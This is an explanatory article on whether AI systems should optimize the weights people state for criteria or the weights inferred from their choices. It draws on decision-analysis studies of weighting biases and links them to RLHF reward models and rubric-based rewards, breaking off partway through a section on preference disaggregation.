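# Stated criteria weights or holistic choices: which should an AI system optimize?

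## What a stated weight and a holistic choice are

An AI system that acts for people needs some record of what they want. People commonly provide one either by saying how much each criterion matters to them or by choosing between whole options. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several respects, have compared these two kinds of answer for decades and often find that they disagree, so a system that follows one may act against the other. This problem affects both assistants with a single user and companies that train language models on the judgments of many people.

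Suppose an assistant is picking a flat for its user, and two are left on the list. Each has a score from 0 to 1 for commute, rent and light, where 1 is best, so a high rent score means a cheap flat. The assistant has two sets of weights for these criteria. The user typed in one set, and the assistant worked out the other from flats the user chose in the past.

| | Commute | Rent | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
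| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Flat B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Weights the user stated | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weights inferred from past choices | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Each flat's score is the sum of its values multiplied by their weights. With the stated weights, flat A scores 0.67 and flat B scores 0.51. With the inferred weights, flat A scores 0.53 and flat B scores 0.69. Only the weights differ, but they change which flat scores higher, and the assistant has to book one viewing.

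Commute, rent and light are *attributes*, or *criteria*, which are features that differ between options and that someone may care about. A *stated weight* is the importance a person says an attribute has, whether as a number, a rank or a score in a marking scheme. A *holistic choice* is a preference between whole options, given without scoring their attributes one by one. A *captured weight* is an attribute's importance as an analyst infers it statistically from holistic choices or from ratings of whole options. The user in the example chose some flats but never gave light a weight of 0.5. Somebody inferred that number, and it can be wrong even when the user chose the flats they wanted.

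### The additive value model

The rule that scored the flats is the *additive value model*:

v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the option's level on attribute i, vᵢ turns that level into a value from 0 (the worst level) to 1 (the best), and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. This model is standard in this branch of decision analysis. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention a version with 134 attributes that analysts built to compare 43 system concepts for the US Air Force. The model is compensatory, meaning that enough light can make up for a bad commute.

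With three or more attributes, an additive function can represent someone's preferences only if the attributes are *mutually preferentially independent*, meaning that the trade-offs a person would make among some attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest. A user who is home in daylight only when the commute is short breaks this condition, because that user will pay more extra rent for daylight in a flat near work than in a distant one. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) treats it as a warning sign when people hesitate over a trade-off and answer that "it depends" on some other criterion.

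The usual way of building these models also requires *difference independence*, which means that an improvement on one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer imagine a person for whom better health is worth more the more years there are to enjoy it. If asked which state of health is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally answer 0.6. But an additive function that ranks the person's options correctly has to put the halfway point at about 0.45. An analyst who uses 0.6 in an additive model may rank the options wrongly, and careful weighting won't correct the error.

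### A weight needs a range

A weight of 0.6 on commute means that moving from the bottom of the commute scale to the top is worth 60% of the value of moving every attribute from bottom to top. If the ends of the commute scale change, the weight must change too.

Suppose the commute scale is linear, from 60 minutes (value 0) to 10 minutes (value 1). Flat A is 15 minutes from work and flat B is 40. The user then adds a cottage 135 minutes away, and the assistant extends the scale to include it. This raises flat A's commute value to 0.96 and flat B's to 0.76. If the user repeats the same weights, 0.6 for commute, 0.3 for rent and 0.1 for light, flat A scores 0.706 and flat B 0.726. The assistant switches to flat B, although neither the flats nor anything the user said about them has changed. Because the commute scale now covers two and a half times as many minutes, the weight on commute should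 have risen to about 0.79, with rent falling to 0.16 and light to 0.05. With those weights, flat A stays ahead, 0.83 to 0.74.

The same thing happens when a range shrinks. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, uses the example of buying a family car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly separates them, even though nearly everyone would call it very important. A heavy weight does harm when the scale runs from the worst car on the list to the best, because a trivial difference in safety then fills the whole scale. On a fixed scale it would do little harm, because every car would get nearly the same points for safety.

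A statement that commute matters twice as much as rent is not yet, by itself, a weight in the model's sense. Parnell and Trainor (2009) write in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* that "there is no mathematical definition of importance weights." They also found that students who said they understood this went back to judging importance alone as soon as they had to weight something familiar.

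### How analysts obtain the two kinds of weight

The simplest way to get stated weights is direct rating, in which people give a number for each attribute on a list. The researcher must still decide what the number should measure. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people who had just chosen between hypothetical schools to rate the importance of each attribute from 1 to 9, and then to say what percentage of their decisions had depended on it. The rating expresses a priority, while the percentage is a report on one's own behaviour, and a person could be right about one and wrong about the other.

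*Swing weighting* includes each attribute's range in the question. The person imagines every attribute at its worst available level and says which one they would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and the person rates the other swings against it. If the flat-hunter gives commute 100, rent 50 and light 17, dividing by the total gives weights of roughly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* reports that weights people state directly as ratios change significantly less than swing weights do when the range changes.

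Captured weights are inferred from people's judgments rather than stated directly. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* (2022) describes a method called policy capturing, in which people judge a series of made-up scenarios whose attributes vary, and the researcher regresses the judgments on the attributes. The coefficients show how much each attribute moved the judgment. When people make choices instead of ratings, the analyst similarly looks for the weights that best account for which option people chose.

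Cash and Oppenheimer had each participant make 14 choices among sets of three schools and estimated a value for every level of every attribute. An attribute's captured weight was the difference in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of those differences over all attributes. If a flat's estimated value rises by 1.5 from the darkest to the brightest, by 0.9 from the longest commute to the shortest and by 0.6 from the most expensive to the cheapest, the captured weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Captured weights therefore depend on ranges, as stated weights do, and the two can be compared fairly only if they refer to the same ranges. In these school studies, stated and captured weights predicted different choices in roughly 16 to 21 per cent of decisions.

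Captured weights also depend on the model the analyst fits. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave people 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes. The full weighted sum best described only about 40 per cent of participants. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute they considered. Graded weights fitted to someone who looks only at the rent may predict that person's choices well enough, but they misdescribe how the person chooses.

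### The same fork in AI training

A *reward model* scores an AI system's outputs, and developers use its scores to train that system. In the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from holistic choices, which people make by comparing responses without having to explain their preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Lambert traces the method to problems that are hard to specify and to the "often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences".

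The usual formula for fitting the reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training is then logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, and only the differences count. Add 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt and the predictions stay exactly as they were. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit, a standard statistical model of choice between two alternatives.

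If the reward were a weighted sum of named attributes, the fitted coefficients would be captured weights, apart from a scaling factor. But the parameters of a language model's reward model normally don't correspond to named attributes. The network learns to reproduce the picks, and nobody can read off how much accuracy counted relative to friendliness.

A *rubric* follows the stated-weight approach. It is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a model uses to score outputs. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as the sum of each criterion's score times its weight, which is the additive value model applied to responses instead of flats. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast a pairwise comparison, which combines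 all the criteria into one verdict, with a rubric, which records which criteria a response met.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write criteria for each medical or scientific prompt and label them by importance. The researchers then set the weights by hand: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for "Pitfall", which a response earns by avoiding a given mistake. The reward is the weight a response earns divided by the total available. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. A response that only meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall gets 1.9 out of 2.9. A response that misses the essential criterion but meets the other three gets the same score. A holistic comparison would show whether people consider the two responses equally good.

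Gunjal and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which a judge model was given the whole rubric and asked for a single overall rating from 1 to 10. This produced the best overall results in their tests. The rating is a holistic judgment made with the criteria in view, so the two routes are less distinct in practice than in their definitions.

The person who states the weights isn't always the person who uses the answer. In the flat example, the user stated them. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of language models on questions about pancreatic cancer, the designer of each rubric states them, not the patient who reads the answer. The designer gives a criterion up to 10 points for importance and can deduct up to 10 for misleading content. Reward models raise a similar problem because they pool the choices of many people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that when those people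 want different things, the fitted reward can act as a hidden social welfare function, an unannounced rule for whose preferences count and how much.

### Prediction, welfare and authority

"Which set of weights is right?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether stated or captured weights better predict the user's choices. An analyst can answer this by holding back some of those choices, scoring the options with each set of weights, and counting how often the top-scoring option is the one the user chose. Captured weights have an advantage because the analyst fitted them to choices of the same kind. Better results on this test show that the assistant can guess which flat the user would take.

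Neither set of weights shows whether the user will be glad of the flat. Which set better serves their welfare depends on how life there turns out, in money, sleep and hours on the train. Someone who picks bright rooms at sunny weekend viewings may spend the next year resenting the journey to work, while someone who puts commute first because it sounds sensible may be miserable in the dark. Evidence on this question has to be collected after the move.

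Stated weights and past choices can also differ in what the person has authorized. A user who types in 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and tells the assistant to go ahead has given an instruction. A user who lets the assistant read old bookings may have agreed only that they can inform the search, not that they can override the stated weights. The Government Analysis Function calls its method normative, not descriptive, meaning that the result shows what to choose to be consistent with preferences already stated but doesn't predict that the decision-maker will be consistent. Authority is less clear for a reward model, because the people who compared the responses are mostly not the people who will use the system.

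The answers can differ in a single case. Suppose the flat-hunter adds a note: "I always fall for bright rooms. Don't let me do it again." The captured weights probably still predict what this user would pick at a viewing, but the user has asked the assistant not to act on them. It remains unclear whether the user would be happier in flat A.

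## How far stated weights and choices diverge, and why

Cash and Oppenheimer measured the gap between the weights people state and the weights inferred from their choices for one kind of decision, choosing a school. The gap varies with the decision and with how researchers ask.

### Comparing the two answers

In *Do people disagree with themselves?*, Bessette, Wilson and Arvai (2021) presented eight decisions to a nationally representative sample of 1,874 people and checked whether their choices agreed with the values and concerns they had stated. The decisions ranged from where to go for dinner to how to deal with climate change, according to the Erb Institute's *Agree to Disagree — with Yourself*. Choices matched stated values less well as decisions became more complex, unfamiliar and risky. People with more education were more consistent.

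Consistency also fell when the options came with extra details, such as brand names or model information. Bessette and colleagues take this as a sign that people use shortcuts in easy decisions. Alternatively, people may have used brand names to judge something missing from the list of criteria, such as reliability. In that case, their choices may still match their values, and the list is incomplete.

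In the project description that accompanies their data, Bessette and colleagues conclude that people have well-established preferences for only the most common decisions. For other decisions, they have to work out an answer on the spot. Psychologists call the result a *constructed preference*. The person forms it while answering a question, so the question helps shape it. If many preferences are like this, asking for weights and asking for a choice can produce two different preferences, and the person may have no truer preference beyond these two.

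Other experiments compare the weights themselves. Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, had 70 people evaluate hypothetical college applicants on two test scores, school grades and extracurricular activity. They obtained weights in five ways:

- regression on 10 or 15 holistic assessments, which gives captured weights
- trade-off questions
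- repeated comparisons of one attribute with another
- dividing 100 points among the attributes
- equal weights for everything, which requires no judgment at all

Each person then compared 20 pairs of applicants, and the researchers checked how well each set of weights predicted the answers. The weights differed systematically between methods, but on average they predicted about as well as each other, except for equal weights, which did clearly worse. Very different weights can therefore lead to much the same choices, for a reason given at the end of this section.

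People may also state noticeably different weights depending on how they are asked. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991) asked 200 people to weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States. They used ratio judgments, swing weighting, trade-off questions and "pricing out", in which people put a money value on an improvement. Ratio and swing weights were fairly consistent and agreed reasonably well with other methods. Trade-off answers were the least internally consistent. Pricing out gave weights unlike the rest, but they came closest to those of managers at the Department of Energy. That match is limited evidence of accuracy, because the managers' weights were also stated weights.

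A small study of energy policy found the reverse pattern, similar weights with different choices. Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John (1987), in *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, asked 37 non-experts to compare nuclear power, coal, and a package of geothermal energy and conservation. People who favoured different options gave largely similar weights and rated the options similarly on each attribute, though each group tilted its ratings somewhat towards its favourite. Additive models built from different people's answers were therefore much alike. They fitted the overall judgments of the pro-conservation group best and generally contradicted those of the pro-nuclear group.

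Stillwell and colleagues suggest that people may have given socially desirable weights, or ignored how far apart the options were on each attribute. The study, with 37 people divided into groups, is too small to show which explanation is right. But an assistant that read only the weights would have concluded that supporters of nuclear power and supporters of conservation wanted the same thing.

### Weights that ignore the range

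The neglect of ranges is the best-documented fault in stated weights. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) set out the correct adjustment in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*. Let w be an attribute's old weight, and let T be its new range of value divided by its old range. Then

new weight of that attribute = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

new weight of any other attribute i = wᵢ / (Tw + 1 − w)

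In the two-flat example, the stated weights are 0.6 for commute, 0.3 for rent and 0.1 for light. Suppose the rent scale is linear, from €1,500 a month (value 0) to €500 (value 1), and flat A costs €1,200 and flat B €900. The user then drops the most expensive and cheapest flats from the search, and the scale now runs from €1,250 to €750. The rent range has halved, so T is 0.5 and the weights should become about 0.71, 0.18 and 0.12. With those weights, flat A wins by 0.70 to 0.51. If the user repeats the old weights, flat A wins by only 0.61 to 0.54.

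If only these two flats are left, the rent scale runs from €1,200 to €900. With the other scales unchanged, flat B scores higher under the old weights (0.63 to 0.58), but flat A still scores higher under correctly adjusted weights (0.73 to 0.53).

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people make this adjustment unaided. Students weighted six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a natural gas plant. They weighted them again after the researchers widened or narrowed the range of one attribute, which was break-ins for the apartments and environmental damage for the plant. The instructions told them to take ranges into account. Twenty students gave usable answers, for a total of 40 revised weights. Only 19 of these moved in the right direction, about what guessing would produce. Most of those 19 moved too little, and just one of the 40 was correct.

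The required changes were mostly small, so random error could have hidden some sensitivity. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with only two attributes. They told students that a car's mileage was twice as important as its weight in pounds, given the mileages available, and then doubled every mileage. The importance ratio should have risen from 2:1 to 4:1. In the group that received the simpler instructions, 24 of 34 students said that nothing should change, and five gave exactly the right answer.

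How the analyst asks for weights makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that direct importance ratings didn't respond to the range of an attribute's values, while swing weights and trade-off judgments did, though less than they should. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Direct ratings reached 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. Under-adjustment may be smaller when analysts infer weights from holistic judgments. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found it with both methods they tried, but less with a regression procedure than with direct ratio judgments.

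Even the better methods can leave enough error to change the decision. Monat imagines a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and is comparing three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest is worst, or tied for worst, on everything else. If the price scale runs only from the cheapest car to the most expensive, the $200 difference is enough to make the cheapest car win. A full correction would cut the weight on price to about 0.18, and the best-performing car would win easily. If the buyer adjusts only as far as an index of 0.62, the weight on price is still about 0.51 and the cheapest car wins by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat chose the prices to produce this result, and says that under-adjustment often doesn't change the final decision.

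The studies aren't unanimous. In an experiment by Goldstein, included in Monat's review, graduate students did change their weights as the range of apartment rents changed. "Error" may also be the wrong word for leaving weights unchanged. People can usually rank attributes by importance before they have seen any options. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that they may have a plausible range in mind, and see no reason to revise their answer because a list has changed. On that view, whoever applies a statement about apartments in general to a particular shortlist is making the mistake.

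### Splitting, equalizing and anchoring

The list of attributes affects the weights people give. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives and varied the number of attributes used to describe them from three to six. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more total weight, an effect called *splitting bias*. If the flat-hunter's form replaced "light" with "window size", "direction the windows face" and "view", light would probably get more total weight than its original 0.1.

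Weber and colleagues found the bias with several weighting techniques, but somewhat less with those that derived weights from holistic judgments. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested whether instruction and training could remove it in a real decision about regulating a lake and river system. Most students in the study avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents, who had to live with the result, gave an attribute more total weight when it was divided into more sub-attributes.

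Rubrics can produce a similar effect even when no one misjudges anything. In the scheme Gunjal and colleagues used, every "Essential" criterion is worth 1.0. A rubric that covers accuracy in four essential lines and clarity in one therefore gives accuracy four times the weight of clarity, whether or not its writer intended that.

*Equalizing bias* is the tendency to give attributes weights that are too similar. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, model people as starting with equal shares of the weight and adjusting too little towards their actual preferences. Weights given by employees of an electric utility fitted this model. It would also explain splitting bias, because an attribute split into three lines on the form starts with three shares.

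The evidence is weaker for equalizing than for splitting. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) tested five weighting methods on 146 students who were choosing a form of public transport. Swing weighting, point allocation and a simple rating method produced more equalizing than two methods that compare attributes in pairs. But *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions and found no evidence of equalizing, although the structure of the list affected the weights substantially.

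Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) point out in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averaging across a group can also make weights look more equal than they are for individuals. If three flat-hunters each give 0.8 to a different attribute and 0.1 to the other two, their average weights are equal, even though each of them strongly favors one attribute.

*Anchoring* means staying too close to a starting point. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) studied it in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, with 336 people who were choosing an apartment by rent, commute and distance to the shops. A trade-off question might be how far the rent would have to fall from €1,500 to be worth as much as cutting the commute from 15 kilometres to 5. People start at €1,500 and tend to stop too soon, so their answer implies that a small saving is worth the whole improvement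 in the commute, which gives rent too much weight.

Sun and colleagues compared two versions of their questions, one using each person's most important attribute as the reference and the other using the least important. The two versions pushed the weights in opposite directions, as expected from the reasoning above. Average weights for the most important, middle and least important attributes were 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14 in one version and 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 in the other. These average shifts are modest, but individual shifts could again be much larger. For one participant, the weight of the middle attribute differed by about 0.66 between the two versions.

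Analysts have remedies for several of these biases, such as asking from both ends and averaging out the errors, which a later section covers.

### What choosing does to the weights

Choosing also introduces distortions. The most relevant is the *prominence effect*, in which people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they make a quantitative judgment about them. Paul Slovic found this effect in experiments he published in 1975. People first adjusted two options until they were equally attractive, and later chose between them. Their choices should have split about evenly, but they mostly took the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important.

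Tversky, Sattath and Slovic developed the idea in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). In one of their problems, about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents in Israel. One programme would cut deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and another would cut them to 570 for $12 million. Of the people asked to choose, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. A second group saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who put the cost of the first programme at $40 million, for example, implied that $55 million was too much. By that reckoning, only 4 per cent of that group favoured the programme that saved more lives.

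The effect persists when the same people answer both questions. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson and colleagues ran experiments with 1,348 people, who were either members of the Swedish public or international experts on health priorities. Participants first set the terms on which a treatment that was better for health and a cheaper one would be equally good. When they then had to choose between the two, the public took the treatment that was better for health in 92 per cent of choices, and the experts did so only slightly less often, in 84 per cent.

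One explanation is that people tend to choose by a qualitative rule, such as taking the option that is better on the most important attribute, but must trade one quantity against another when they fill in a number. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* supports this. Its participants favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched options or gave them a money value. Ratings fell in between.

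The weights inferred from people's holistic judgments can depend on the kind of judgment collected. *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions* (Lee and Hare, 2021) analysed six datasets in which people rated snack foods one at a time and also chose between them. The relative importance of the foods' attributes differed reliably between the two tasks. Models that let this importance change fitted people's choices, response times and confidence better than models that held it constant.

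Equalizing makes stated weights too even, and prominence makes choices rely too much on a single attribute, so captured weights could be steeper than stated ones even if the person's values haven't changed. But prominence can't explain the choices of the flat-hunter from the first section. This user called commute the most important attribute, so prominence would pull them towards flat A, with its short commute, yet the weight inferred from their past choices was highest for light. Possible explanations include a sunny viewing, a shortlist that happened to favour bright flats, and a liking for light that the user underrated when filling in the form.

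### Shortlists and second answers

Which of two options people prefer can depend on what else is on the list. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, describe several of these *context effects*. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is similar to an existing one but worse makes the existing one more popular. For example, adding a flat that resembled flat A but had a slightly longer commute and slightly higher rent would lead more people to choose flat A. In the similarity effect, the added option is about as good as the one it resembles, and the dissimilar option becomes more popular. If a list has a cheap car and an expensive, high-quality one, adding a second expensive, high-quality car leads more people to pick the cheap one.

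On fixed scales, no single set of weights in an additive model can reproduce these reversals, because flat A's score doesn't depend on whether a third flat exists. An analyst who fits weights to choices from such lists will attribute the list's influence to the person's priorities. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, describe the attraction effect as robust when the options are presented as numbers, as they are in most experiments of this kind but only in some real shopping.

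People also change their answers when nothing about the options has changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions appeared in every session with the layout shuffled. The researchers repeated questions because developers who train AI tools on people's moral judgments usually ask each question once.

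When one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, people gave the same answer about 99 per cent of the time. They were less consistent on harder pairs. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited seven years, but was likely to be able to work more afterwards. About 63 per cent of answers favoured the first patient, and participants contradicted their own usual answer 14 per cent of the time on average. Across the researchers' two studies, people changed their answers to controversial questions around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. In the larger study, only five of 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated question.

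Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, and when a pop-up window let them go back, they did so less than 2 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also scored the patients using captured weights estimated for each participant, and found that answers changed more often when the two patients' scores were close.

People do not always answer the same question the same way, which limits how well any set of weights can predict their choices. If someone gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 14 per cent of the time, and those errors are not failures of the person's stated weights. Some of the measured gap between weights and choices is therefore variation in the choices. That variation is concentrated in close calls, which are also the comparisons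 an analyst most needs. An easy pair, where one patient is better in nearly every respect, reveals very little about how someone trades years of life against years of waiting.

### When the difference changes the decision

Weights can differ a great deal without changing what the assistant recommends. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, where only one revised weight was correct, the students' weights gave a different best option from the correct weights in 3 of 40 cases. Decision analysts call this the *flat maximum* because a plot of decision quality against the weights is nearly level around its highest point, so moderately wrong weights make the decision only slightly worse.

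Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* popularized a related point. It presented evidence that linear models predict numerical outcomes better than expert intuition does, even when their weights haven't been optimized, and that equal weights do quite well. Equal weights clearly lost in Schoemaker and Waid's study, which shows that Dawes's finding has limits. Their applicants were hypothetical, and good grades and good test scores need not go together in invented applicants as they tend to in real ones.

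The flat maximum depends heavily on whether attributes rise and fall together. Suppose an assistant scores a long list of flats twice, once with weights wᵢ and once with weights uᵢ, where each set adds up to 1. Assume also that the values on every attribute are equally spread out and that every pair of attributes has the same correlation, ρ. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

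r = [(1 − ρ)Σwᵢuᵢ + ρ] / √{[(1 − ρ)Σwᵢ² + ρ] × [(1 − ρ)Σuᵢ² + ρ]}

For the flat-hunter's stated weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and captured weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), this gives:

| Correlation between attributes (ρ) | Correlation between the two sets of scores (r) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| −0.3 | 0.32 |
| −0.4 | 0.03 |

In a city where the bright flats are also cheap and central, a user's stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices produce almost the same ranking. But the two rankings are almost unrelated when every advantage on one criterion means a disadvantage on another.

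Real searches tend to move down this table as they go on. At the start, the list includes dark, expensive flats far from work, which any reasonable weights will reject. Once those are gone, choosing between the remaining flats usually means trading one criterion against another. A test on the full list can therefore make the choice of weights look unimportant, although the user mainly wants help with the last few flats.

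Flats A and B are at that stage. Flat A is 0.5 better on commute, while flat B is 0.3 better on rent and 0.5 better on light, so flat A wins only if

0.5 × commute weight > 0.3 × rent weight + 0.5 × light weight

An error the size of the average anchoring effect wouldn't change which flat ranks first. Flat A stays ahead by more than 0.1 with either of the average sets of weights that Sun and colleagues obtained, taking commute as the most important attribute and light as the least. The gap between this user's stated and captured weights is much larger. Flat A leads by 0.16 with the stated weights, and flat B leads by 0.16 with the captured ones. If an assistant averaged the two sets of weights, giving 0.45 for commute, 0.25 for rent and 0.3 for light, the flats would tie and it couldn't recommend one over the other.

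## The case for optimizing choices

People who want AI systems to optimize choices regard a person's choices as the preference itself, or at least the best record of it. On this view, stated weights are only the person's theory about that preference, so the system should go by the choices when the two disagree.

Economists call the view *revealed preference theory*. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, who wanted to rid economics of utility because nobody seemed able to measure it. Later economists brought utility back as a summary of behaviour. A utility function can reproduce someone's choices if they are consistent enough, which rules out, for example, taking flat A over flat B in one search and B over A in the next. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices.

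Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a modern version, in which preferring A to B means choosing A over B, or being disposed to. The person may act from habit, impulse, duty or calculation, as long as the choices are consistent. Researchers have applied the same mathematics to rats and pigeons. Thoma sees this generality as an advantage, since people choose in different ways at different times and psychologists disagree about how.

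But choices also depend on beliefs. Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, and so hasn't revealed a taste for wasabi. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that analysts must take some account of the chooser's mind when they describe the options, so they would describe Sam as having chosen avocado. This fix is hard to apply to reward models. Someone who misses a false claim in a response has chosen a response that seemed accurate, but the developer trains the reward model on the actual text, including the false claim.

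Psychologists took a similar approach to expert judgment. In *judgment analysis*, an expert's policy is the pattern in their judgments. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe a 1954 study in which ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from a Rorschach inkblot test. A regression fitted to each clinician's judgments of half the patients predicted their judgments of the other half, with a median correlation of 0.85. The clinicians' judgments had a median correlation of only 0.47 with the patients' IQ scores, so the regressions captured the clinicians' errors too.

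Thoma explains what "preference" means in economic models, and judgment analysis describes how people judge. Neither implies that an assistant should give people what they choose. That recommendation also requires the premise that people's choices are a good guide to what they want or what is good for them.

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from choices, an analyst first collects comparisons, such as flat B over flat A. The analyst then assumes a *random-utility model*, in which an option's appeal at the moment of choice is a stable reward r plus a random disturbance ε:

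U₁ = r₁ + ε₁ and U₂ = r₂ + ε₂

The person takes option 1 if U₁ is higher, which happens when ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than r₁ − r₂. If the disturbances are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then their difference follows a logistic distribution. The probability of choosing option 1 is therefore

P = σ(r₁ − r₂)

which is the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* traces a line from Daniel McFadden's work on such models in the 1970s to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

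The analyst next works out how probable the whole record of choices would be for any given set of rewards. If the choices are independent, the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term per comparison:

log L = Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make this sum as large as possible. For flats, the reward can be the additive score multiplied by a number s, which is larger for people who choose more consistently. Suppose s is 10 and the user picks flat B. The captured weights put B ahead by 0.16, so the reward gap is 1.6 and the pick had a probability of 83 per cent. Under the stated weights, its probability was 17 per cent, so the choice is evidence for the captured weights. If s were 2, the probabilities would be 58 and 42 per cent, and the analyst would learn very little from a single choice.

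For language models, developers replace the weighted sum with a neural network and keep the same likelihood. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's reward up and the rejected one's down, and the push is stronger when the network gave the choice a lower probability. At a probability of 0.88, the push is about a seventh as strong as at 0.12.

Rewards fitted to people's choices can contradict those choices. In one setting of an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), about 60 per cent of people prefer response A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C. A wins both its comparisons, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B's large win over C outweighs A's narrow win over B. This can happen when B's advantage over C is obvious and A's advantages take careful reading to notice. Xing also found cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, where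 people compare chatbots' answers. The cycles were larger than sampling noise would produce, and no single scale of rewards can represent them.

### Learning from a few rankings

An analyst with one client usually can't collect thousands of comparisons. *Preference disaggregation* works from a few options that the client has ranked or sorted. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, UTA. The analyst divides each attribute's range into intervals and lets value rise by a different amount in each, so cutting a commute from 60 minutes to 50 can be worth more than cutting it from 20 to 10. Each ranked pair becomes a constraint that the preferred option must score higher. An optimization program then finds the value function that violates the constraints least. An attribute's weight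 is the total rise in value across its range.

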